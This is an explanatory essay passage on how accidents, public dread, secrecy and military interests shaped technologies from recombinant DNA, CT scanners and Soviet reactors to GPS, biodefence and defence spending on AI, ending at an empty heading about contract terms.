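In recombinant DNA research, biologists join DNA from different organisms and usually grow it in bacteria. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

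About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They also advised against a few experiments altogether. The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, which it could enforce easily because it paid for much of the research.

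The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, until a panel of local residents recommended allowing it with a few extra precautions. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the decade, after years of experiments had caused no known harm. In 1982 the FDA approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

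Nobody can tell whether the precautions agreed at Asilomar, which is often held up as a model, prevented an accident or whether the danger was always slight. The scientists also gave up little by waiting, because hardly any companies had yet invested in the technique and the pause covered only some experiments. The organisers made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda.

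### Overdoses and safer scanners

The best measurement of how an accident affects research comes from medical imaging. A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture, and a chest scan delivers about 350 times as much radiation as a chest X-ray. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose because the scanner settings were wrong. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles about medical radiation over two years.

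In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied how manufacturers responded. They divided American patents on radiation-based diagnostic devices into 140 technical categories. Eight dealt with safety, such as shielding or dose control, and the other 132 served as a comparison group. They counted applications from 2005 to 2015 that led to a patent.

Before the news, the two groups had followed similar trends. If the earlier gap between them had persisted, the average safety category would have received 1.63 patent applications a year from 2010. It received 1.78 more than that, an increase of about 110%.

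Manufacturers may have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would reduce patenting in the comparison group and exaggerate this increase. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared the safety categories with devices that don't use radiation, such as ultrasound machines, and with implants such as artificial joints. The estimated increases were 56 to 87%, or 36% when they excluded companies that patented in both groups. It is fairly clear that safety patenting rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. It was also small in absolute terms, at about 14 additional patents a year across all eight categories, compared with nearly 400 a year in the comparison categories combined.

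Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices rose by about 30% relative to those for other medical devices, though this estimate is less certain. Hospitals replaced their CT scanners sooner but performed fewer high-dose scans. Fear thus reduced use of the technology while increasing demand for safer versions.

Some of the new features were simple, such as an alert when an operator chose an unusually high dose. Others needed a different way of turning the X-ray measurements into a picture. Engineers had known of this method for decades but shelved it because it was slow and gave poorer images. It became worth developing once hospitals wanted lower doses. Publicity about the accidents therefore partly undid a lock-in, whereas reactor accidents did not displace the light-water design.

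Galasso and Luo attribute the change mainly to demand, but regulators also contributed. The FDA found that the scanners had met its rules, but wrote to the manufacturers' association to suggest safety improvements. The rise in patents became statistically clear only in 2013, after the industry had been discussing new standards for several years. New legislation can't explain the rise, because a bill in Congress to require certified operators never passed.

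### Why a small accident can carry a large signal

The overdoses in Los Angeles alarmed people across the country, even though none of the patients died immediately. The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation for such reactions in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new, voluntary or deadly each one was. Two factors accounted for most of the differences. One was dread, which is high for hazards that people feel they can't control and that could kill many at once. The other was how unknown a hazard seems, which is high when it is new, invisible or slow to cause harm.

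In one of these surveys, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts based their ratings mainly on expected deaths, whereas the public's ratings were closely related to dread.

Slovic argues that people also treat an accident as a signal about what might happen next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families involved, because people know roughly how often trains crash. A minor accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more alarm, because people take it as evidence that the experts don't have the technology under control.

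Retreating from a new technology after a single accident can be reasonable. Suppose people think a technology is probably safe, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, but see a 5% probability that it is dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the technology is dangerous rises from 5% to 84%, and the expected chance of an accident the following year becomes 14 times as high. This calculation doesn't depend on how many people died. For a technology with a thousand accidents on record, one more would hardly change the estimate. Galasso and Luo make the same point about driverless cars, where a couple of fatal crashes can greatly increase the perceived risk.

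The calculation leaves out dread, which can make people react more strongly than the evidence justifies. It also assumes people hear about every accident, but newspapers cover some accidents more than others. There is little direct evidence of how one event changes these perceptions. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared small surveys from just before and just after the accident. Dread of nuclear power rose, as Slovic's account would predict. But people also felt the risk was better known and rated its severity lower, which is harder to explain.

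### Conditions for repair

Five conditions seem to separate accidents that led to repairs from those that led to retreat. The entries in the table below are rough judgements, and the last row refers to the history of American reactors.

| Case | Could engineers fix the cause? | Substitute for the technology | Who gains from a halt? | Small failures to learn from | Public dread | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
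| Comet | Yes, in four years | Propeller aircraft | Other aircraft makers | Few | High | Rivals sold most of the jets |
| 737 MAX | Yes, in 20 months | Few on long routes | Airbus | Many | High | The aircraft returned |
| Gene therapy | Only with new viruses | Depends on the disease | Nobody obvious | Many, mostly unreported | Moderate | Long retreat, then recovery |
| Recombinant DNA | Precautions in advance | Few | Nobody obvious | None known | High | Work resumed under rules |
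| CT scanners | Yes | Other scans, for some uses | Makers of other scanners | Many | Low | Safer scanners |
| US reactors after 1979 | Partly, at high cost | Coal and gas | Coal and gas companies | Many | Very high | Almost no new orders |

Work resumes more easily after an accident if engineers can find and fix the fault. The first attempt to repair the Comet failed because nobody knew what had caused the crashes. In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, greater fear raises total investment only if existing products are much less safe than science allows. Scanner makers could make their machines much safer, while gene therapists in 1999 had no safe virus ready to use. Three Mile Island doesn't fit this pattern well. Investigators soon found out what had gone wrong and the industry improved its training and instruments, yet reactor orders did not return. The cost of the repair probably explains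 some of the difference. New software adds little to the price of an airliner, but new safety rules made reactors much more expensive.

After an accident, the effect of a substitute depends on whether it uses the same technology. An airline that distrusts the Boeing 737 MAX can buy an Airbus, which moves sales from one aircraft maker to another. A power company that distrusts reactors can burn gas, which reduces demand for nuclear power as a whole. Gene therapy shrank even though many patients had no other treatment, because the investors who financed trials could put their money into other drugs. Regulators paid more attention to patients' alternatives. After the leukaemia cases, the FDA's advisers recommended continuing the treatment for children without a suitable bone-marrow donor.

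Rivals can also turn an accident into a lasting restriction, as fossil-fuel companies may have helped do after Chernobyl. Airbus had a motive to exploit Boeing's trouble, but it also had a strong interest in people still trusting airliners and the agencies that certify them. Companies outside an industry don't have that reason for restraint. Backlash can also arise without pressure from commercial rivals. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for about six years, although no accident had happened. Environmental groups and worried shoppers did much more to bring this about than competitors did. Shoppers, who could easily buy ordinary food, had less to gain from engineered crops than diabetics had from engineered insulin.

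Frequent small failures let engineers correct faults before many people die. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, which gives investigators a constant supply of near misses to study. The Comet gave them much less to study, because no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights by July 1953. But warnings alone are not enough, as the 737 MAX shows. The day before one crashed in Indonesia, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. After the crash, American regulators estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a repair. They let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second aircraft crashed before the repair was ready. In gene therapy, researchers had seen hundreds of serious side effects but had not reported most of them in time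 for others to learn from them.

Dread is the hardest condition to apply. Radiation is among the most dreaded hazards, but people fear it less when a doctor uses it for their own benefit. In the League of Women Voters' ranking, medical X-rays came 22nd out of 30, although experts ranked them 7th. This helps explain why the overdoses were not disastrous for CT scanners. Recombinant DNA was also unfamiliar and frightening in 1974, but most of the research resumed within a few years. The scientists had disclosed the danger themselves before anyone was hurt, whereas Gelsinger's family learned of the monkey deaths only after he had died.

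## What happens when military interests and public safety concerns meet?

American regulators issued 23 construction permits for nuclear power projects in 1974 and only two in 1979. Pope identifies those two as the last of the century in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. But the US Navy kept buying reactors. Between 1981 and 1997 it commissioned 18 Ohio-class missile submarines, each with one reactor, as well as dozens of attack submarines and several nuclear aircraft carriers.

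### The Navy keeps its reactors

Most of what stopped the utilities did not affect the Navy. The Navy had no good substitute for reactors, because a diesel submarine has to come up for air. The civilian regulator doesn't license naval reactors, so opponents didn't have the public hearings they had used to delay power stations. Opponents had some success in foreign ports, such as when New Zealand banned nuclear-powered ships by law in 1987, but this only limited where the ships could go.

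An accident had already tested the Navy's commitment. On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher*, the first of a new class, sank during a deep test dive off New England with all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. In the Navy's account, the crew then couldn't blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise because ice had blocked the air pipes.

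The shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's about 3,000 similar joints with ultrasound and found 14% of them below standard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in total. But it tested only as many as it could without delaying the submarine.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. Workers must sign records of the materials, work and tests for these parts, and auditors check the records. The Navy won't certify a submarine without these records, even if the work was good.

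Sullivan counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one in the following forty years, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the 16 sank before 1946. The Navy lost three from 1946 to 1963. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2003, so a single loss is still a large improvement. Maintaining that improvement took continued effort. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made the Navy complacent and that people were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

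The loss of the *Thresher* led to repairs, and the Navy went on building nuclear submarines. But the accident happened far out at sea and harmed nobody on land, so it doesn't show that the Navy could have survived a serious reactor accident. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, Rickover expected any serious nuclear accident to delay his programme greatly and end his career.

Civilians gained little from the naval orders of these years, which paid for compact reactors that power companies couldn't buy. The Navy's safety methods did spread to civilian plants to some extent. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's nuclear plants, and its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*.

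### What the Chernobyl operators weren't told

The Navy kept most of its *Thresher* inquiry from the public for decades. It began releasing the papers in September 2020, after a lawsuit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy still gave the lessons to the shipyards and crews that needed them. In the Soviet Union, secrecy kept safety lessons even from the people who operated the reactors.

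The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, which uses graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water as a coolant. A light-water reactor uses water for both, so losing water weakens the chain reaction. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons when water turns to steam, and the steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water did. The reaction can therefore speed up, which makes more heat and more steam.

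The first large RBMK station, near Leningrad, belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, which had the deliberately bland name Ministry of Medium Machine Building. In *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct the night of 29–30 November 1975, mostly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core and made it hard to restart. To overcome this, the crew broke the rules and withdrew almost all the control rods. One small part of the core heated up so quickly that a fuel channel burst. The station released radioactive material, and nobody told the people living nearby.

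The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident internally. It did not let Energy Ministry staff take part or read the findings, even though the Energy Ministry was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log, because the director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the other ministry. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

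According to Yusov and colleagues, the designers did add control rods and set a minimum, equivalent to 15 rods, that had to stay in the core. The operators at Chernobyl knew about this rule but apparently not the reason for it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the agency's safety advisers, found that they thought the minimum was there to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that having fewer rods in place made the reactor more likely to run out of control. On the night of the explosion, they went below the minimum.

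Secrecy is only part of the explanation. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina station in Lithuania discovered a flaw in the control rods. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The chief designer told the other RBMK stations about the flaw and promised changes, but he made none, and the stations did not adopt the precautions he recommended. The Soviet nuclear industry had also failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which were public.

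Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who led a later Soviet inquiry, mostly blames economics. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the government wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas. Soviet factories couldn't make enough pressure vessels for the safer light-water reactors but could easily make parts for the RBMK. Within about two days of the Leningrad accident, the government approved two more RBMKs for Chernobyl.

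Secrecy and economics probably worked together. The government had a strong economic reason to keep building, and because the weapons ministry answered to no outside critics, nobody could make it stop and fix the design. Yusov and colleagues suggest that openness might have prevented the disaster. This is plausible, but the response to the Ignalina warning gives reason to doubt it.

After the explosion, Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were almost entirely to blame. Steinberg says that researchers at the Kurchatov Institute, which had supervised the reactor's design, had already concluded that the control rods and the steam effect caused the explosion. Meanwhile, engineers repaired the remaining RBMKs by using more highly enriched fuel, replacing the faulty rods and cutting the rods' drop time from 18 seconds to 12. They could have made many of these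 changes years earlier. Keeping the faults quiet helped the Soviet Union build reactors faster for a decade, but it led to an accident that slowed construction in much of the world.

### Helium for airships

In the 1930s, airship makers outside the United States knew that helium was safer than hydrogen, but they couldn't get it. Both gases are lighter than air and can keep an airship afloat, but only hydrogen burns. The United States had almost all the world's helium, and Congress restricted its export in the 1920s because the armed forces wanted it for their own airships. Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025) dates the effective ban to 1927, while other accounts date it to an act of 1925. Both dates are years before the Nazis came to power, so Congress did not aim the ban at them.

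The Zeppelin company planned the *Hindenburg* with helium in mind, partly because the British airship R101 had crashed and burned in 1930, killing 48 people. When it couldn't get any helium, it used hydrogen. Hydrogen was also commercially attractive because it provides more lift. The National Research Council's *The Impact of Selling the Federal Helium Reserve* (2000) puts the difference at about 7%. An airship's own weight doesn't change with the gas, so if the ship weighs half of what hydrogen can lift, switching to helium reduces the capacity left for fuel, passengers and cargo by about 13%. Before the 1937 season, the company used some of the extra lift to add cabins.

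The *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, and 36 people died. At first the disaster made the American government more willing to share its helium. In a letter in President Roosevelt's papers, several cabinet members, including the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, argued that the United States should export surplus helium, with safeguards against military use, partly to protect airship passengers. Congress changed the law that September.

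Germany arranged to buy 18 million cubic feet of helium, about two and a half times what the *Hindenburg* had held. The Dominion's *EXPORT OF HELIUM* (1938) reported that the US government granted a licence on 8 February 1938, but that the two sides then couldn't agree on a contract that definitely ruled out military use. Germany annexed Austria on 12 March, and by the end of the month Interior Secretary Harold Ickes had refused the sale. A sale needed the unanimous approval of a board of officials. Press Association's *HELIUM GAS* reported that Roosevelt said in May that he had no legal power to overrule Ickes, although the other five board members didn't think the quantity was militarily important.

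According to Papers Past's *HELIUM BAN*, Roosevelt's highest military advisers favoured selling helium to Germany in 1938, but Ickes, a civilian minister, blocked the sale on military grounds. The Spectator's *For Military Purposes* (1938) called the refusal inconsistent, since America freely exported many other goods that armies used. But Ickes's suspicion had some basis. The new German airship flew on hydrogen instead, without paying passengers, and in 1939 it carried equipment along the British coast to spy on radar stations.

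Helium would probably have prevented the fire, but it probably wouldn't have saved the passenger airship. The US Navy had helium and still lost three large airships, the *Shenandoah*, *Akron* and *Macon*, to bad weather between 1925 and 1935. Pan American's flying boats, which were much faster, began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in June 1939. The restriction kept civilian airships on the more dangerous gas but had less effect on air travel as a whole. The Navy's losses also weaken Brauer's argument that war unfairly favoured the aeroplane over the airship, because airships had serious problems even when the military gave them everything they needed.

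### Anthrax letters and laboratory accidents

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The NIH, a civilian agency, then increased its spending on research into defence against biological weapons from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003.

The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one of the Army's biodefence scientists carried out the attack that led to the growth of biodefence.

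More research meant more laboratories handling dangerous microbes and more people with access to them. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that no agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Local opposition also grew. In 2003 Boston University won federal money for a laboratory to study the deadliest viruses. Residents objected to having it in a crowded neighbourhood and went to court. The laboratory did not get final approval for this work until December 2017, nine years after construction ended.

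The extra money also changed what biologists studied. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that biodefence was displacing other research. They said that NIH grants for likely weapons agents, such as anthrax and plague, had increased about fifteenfold while grants for other microbes had fallen. NIH officials replied that the biodefence money was new and had not come out of other budgets. Some of it later helped civilians. The vaccine that doctors used against mpox in 2022, for example, existed largely because the government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack.

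In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Supporters said it could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, while critics feared an accident could start a pandemic. This work is less closely linked to the anthrax letters, because bird flu outbreaks in Asia had given governments separate reasons to fund it.

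In the summer of 2014, mistakes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten smallpox vials in an NIH storeroom. Nobody fell ill, and neither incident involved gain-of-function research. But on 17 October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty projects, some of which the NIH soon exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments. By early 2019 reviewers had approved two bird flu projects.

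The Covid-19 pandemic then made the subject much more political, because some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. The order also suspended such funding elsewhere until the White House produced a new policy, which was due within 120 days. In July the NIH identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order, including work on tuberculosis that many researchers considered routine. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy.

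The delay left researchers unsure which experiments were allowed. The 2014 pause had named three groups of viruses, so most laboratories could tell that it didn't apply to them. The 2025 order relied on a broad definition that officials still had to interpret. Both measures slowed a small part of biology, much smaller than the part the anthrax letters had sped up.

### A lost airliner and GPS

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had drifted hundreds of kilometres off course into Soviet airspace, probably because the crew had set the autopilot wrongly. Two weeks later the White House announced that civil aircraft could use the Global Positioning System (GPS), the Pentagon's satellite navigation system, free of charge once it was ready.

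Civilian use of GPS was already planned before Reagan's announcement, though people often describe him as opening a secret military system to the public. GPS satellites sent out two kinds of signal from the first launch in 1978, and the less precise one was not encrypted. In a 1980 navigation plan, the federal government expected civilians to use it, and by 1982 companies were selling GPS receivers to surveyors. Reagan mainly turned this expectation into a presidential promise. His promise that use would be free also mattered, because officials had considered charging civilians.

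GPS couldn't have saved the airliner in 1983, when only a few test satellites were in orbit. The White House expected the system to be ready in 1988, but the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 helped to delay it. The Pentagon had planned to launch the satellites on the Space Shuttle, and the accident grounded the shuttles for more than two years. GPS did not become fully operational until 1995.

The armed forces still didn't want an enemy to have the best version, so from 1990 they deliberately blurred the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres. During the Gulf War they ran short of military receivers, so they bought thousands of commercial ones and temporarily switched off the blurring to help their own troops. President Clinton permanently ended the blurring in May 2000. By then civilians had developed ways to correct most of the error, and the American armed forces could jam the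 signal in a war zone instead. The commercial market influenced which version of GPS civilians got at least as much as the 1983 disaster did.

### From fallout to power stations

Protests against nuclear weapons tests began well before large protests against nuclear power. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that came from the tests and behaves like calcium in the body. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

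Many people who opposed the tests supported nuclear power in those years or had no opinion about it. Still, opponents of power stations could now draw on a decade of public argument about radiation. In 1962 New York's electricity company applied to build a large reactor at Ravenswood, in a crowded part of Queens. Residents and politicians quickly organised against it, according to Pope. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that he wouldn't dream of living in Queens if the company built it. The company withdrew, and the industry moved towards remote sites.

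A dispute about fallout from nuclear weapons tests led directly to one about reactors. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American babies and foetuses. The Atomic Energy Commission had two of its own scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, examine the claim. Tamplin thought the figure was about a hundred times too high. He and Gofman also looked at how much radiation the Commission allowed the nuclear industry to release. They estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, it would cause at least 16,000 extra cancers a year. The Commission replied, correctly, that actual doses from power stations were far below the limit. In 1971 it nevertheless proposed cutting the permitted doses from light-water reactors to about a hundredth of the old level. Gofman and Tamplin became two of the best-known critics of nuclear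 power.

Some protest groups that opposed nuclear weapons also came to oppose reactors. Greenpeace began with a 1971 voyage to protest an American nuclear test in Alaska and later campaigned against nuclear power stations. Quaker peace activists helped found the alliance that occupied the Seabrook reactor site in 1977, when police arrested about 1,400 people. According to Pope, Vietnam War protesters were already suspicious of civilian nuclear power. The activists' methods, such as mass sit-ins, were as useful to the campaign against reactors as their views on radiation.

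Japan and France show that distrust of nuclear weapons did not automatically spread to nuclear power. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons after the fishing-boat incident, but Japan went on to build 54 power reactors. France tested weapons until 1996 and gets most of its electricity from reactors. Both countries had little coal or oil, and their governments gave local opponents few ways to block a power station. In the United States, opponents could use licensing hearings and the courts, so distrust that began with weapons tests had more effect on what utilities could build.

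### The cases compared

The entries below are rough judgements. The cases are famous and the forces in them are easy to see, so they can't show how often each combination occurs.

| Case | Forces that met | Effect on pace | Effect on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US naval reactors | Military demand against accident, cost and opposition | Naval building continued, with little help to civilian orders | Money went to compact reactors for ships, though some safety methods reached power stations |
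| Soviet RBMK | Military secrecy and economic pressure against known faults | Faster building until 1986, slower afterwards | A flawed design stayed in production, and full repairs came only after the disaster |
| Helium and airships | Military caution against fire safety | Probably small, because aeroplanes were already taking over | Passenger airships stayed on hydrogen |
| Biodefence | Attack, then defence money, then accidents and opposition | Much faster overall, with pauses for a small group of experiments | More work on likely weapons agents, possibly at the expense of other microbes |
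| GPS and flight 007 | Civilian disaster and a military system | Small, because planners already expected civilian use | A free civilian signal became a presidential promise |
| Weapons tests and power stations | Opposition to weapons spreading to civilian use | Slower in the United States, with little visible effect in France or Japan | Tighter radiation limits and more remote sites |

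## How much influence does defence funding have over general-purpose AI?

In the 1960s, the American defence budget paid for much of the world's AI research. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 for a computing project that included its AI group, and soon also supported AI laboratories at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Few other funders would spend that much on machines that might one day reason or understand speech. J. C. R. Licklider, who started the ARPA programme, preferred to pick good researchers and let them choose their own problems.

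### When the money stopped

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military function. ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, then asked for results it could use. From 1971 it spent about $15 million on a five-year speech-recognition programme. Carnegie Mellon's system, Harpy, could recognise sentences made from about a thousand words and met the programme's targets. But it was slow, and speakers had to keep to a fixed grammar. DARPA declined to fund a successor, and by the mid-1970s money for AI was hard to find.

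DARPA renewed its AI funding in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over a decade. Its goals included a driverless vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the agency's computing office and cut AI funding heavily.

Defence cuts slowed AI research both times, but they weren't the only cause. Britain cut its AI funding after a critical report to a civilian research council in 1973, so civilian funders were disappointed with the results too. In the late 1980s the commercial market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, was also collapsing. The special computers that ran these programs cost far more than ordinary workstations, which had become almost as good.

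Defence money contributed less to the methods behind today's models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, moved to Canada in 1987 partly because he disliked relying on American military funding. In 2012 his group in Toronto trained a record-breaking image-recognition program on two graphics cards designed for video games. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. DARPA still funded AI in those years, and Apple's assistant Siri grew out of one of its projects, but by then researchers had other sources of funding.

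### What the Pentagon buys now

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the full amount was not guaranteed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI's contract runs for two years, so it can bring in at most about $100 million a year.

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a year, had passed $40 billion. The contract accounts for at most 0.25% of that. Even in June 2025, when the run rate was about $10 billion, it would have been about 1%.

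In 1968, the American government still accounted for 37% of integrated-circuit sales. To account for the same share of OpenAI's sales, the Pentagon would have to spend about $15 billion a year with the company, which is 150 times the annual maximum under their contract.

One contract with one company is a narrow measure, because the Pentagon also gets AI models through cloud-computing companies and some of its purchases are secret. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) gives a broader count of 1,743 federal AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, under which agencies had committed $7.2 billion. The contracts would be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used every option to buy more, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

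Agencies had committed less than 8% of the larger figure, which makes it easy to misread. The count also covers only contracts whose descriptions contain the term "AI", so it includes projects in which AI plays a small part and misses AI projects described in other words. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the researchers' own summary (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the largest suppliers. These organisations mostly build software for the government or advise it, and they don't make the leading general-purpose models.

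Even if all $7.2 billion had gone to OpenAI, it would have averaged $2.9 billion a year over the two and a half years of the count, or 7% of the company's run rate in August 2026. In 1978, the government still accounted for a larger share than that of integrated-circuit sales.

Military purchases are therefore much too small to set the pace of general-purpose AI. It is a clear case of spin-on, because civilians bought it first. But the purchases are growing fast. Dawson and colleagues put the committed total at $675 million in 2024, so it rose more than tenfold in about two years. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. Vincent (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Anthropic was not on the list.

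### Drones, data centres and the 2027 budget

The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025 to work on drones and other uncrewed weapons. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, which began that October, more than 240 times as much as the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026).

Nearly all of that, $53.6 billion, appears in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The Trump administration has used this older name for the Defense Department since September 2025. The overview also lists a request for another $48.9 billion for AI under separate headings. The last column below is a rough judgement.

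| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | Likely benefit to makers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed vehicles | 16.9 | Little |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Little |
| Supplying drones in a war zone | 13.5 | Little |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 | Some |
| Training, staff and maintenance | 4.3 | Little |
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 | Some, though chip makers and builders would gain more |
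| Secret AI projects | 2.4 | Unknown |
| AI for intelligence, cyber operations and maintenance | 0.5 | Probably the most for its size |

Most of the drone money would buy hardware. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, an existing programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or about $2,900 each. A drone at that price may carry a small program that recognises targets, but it can't carry a large language model. Orders on this scale could make motors, batteries and cameras cheaper for civilian drone makers, much as missile orders made integrated circuits cheaper, but they would do little for the makers of chatbots.

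The computing request matters more for general-purpose AI. It includes $29.5 billion for secure data centres and their first supercomputers, which could train and run large models, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. But the whole $46 billion request is only about 6% of the $725 billion that Tom's Hardware reported Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were planning to invest in 2026. If chips remain scarce, the Pentagon's order might also delay some civilian data centres instead of adding to the total.

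Congress has approved very little of this. The administration put all $102.5 billion into a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. By October the House had agreed to a plan with only $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had not acted. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to keep pressing for the full amount whatever happened in the November elections, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

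After the elections, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee published a defence bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the bill gives the autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion, about thirteen times what the group received the year before but less than 6% of the request. Munitions and missile defence seem to take most of the $69 billion, so the rest can't cover anything close to $46 billion of AI computing.

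The committee objects more to the method than to the aim. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash" won't achieve it alone. In late November the bill still had to pass the Senate and be reconciled with the House version, and temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December. If the $350 billion package doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

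Manufacturers can still respond to the prospect of military orders, as Texas Instruments did in the 1960s. The Pentagon has said that if Congress refuses the money, it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones. A drone maker might reasonably build a factory on that basis, but the prospect of military orders should make little difference to OpenAI and Google because they have so much civilian demand.

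### The terms of a contract

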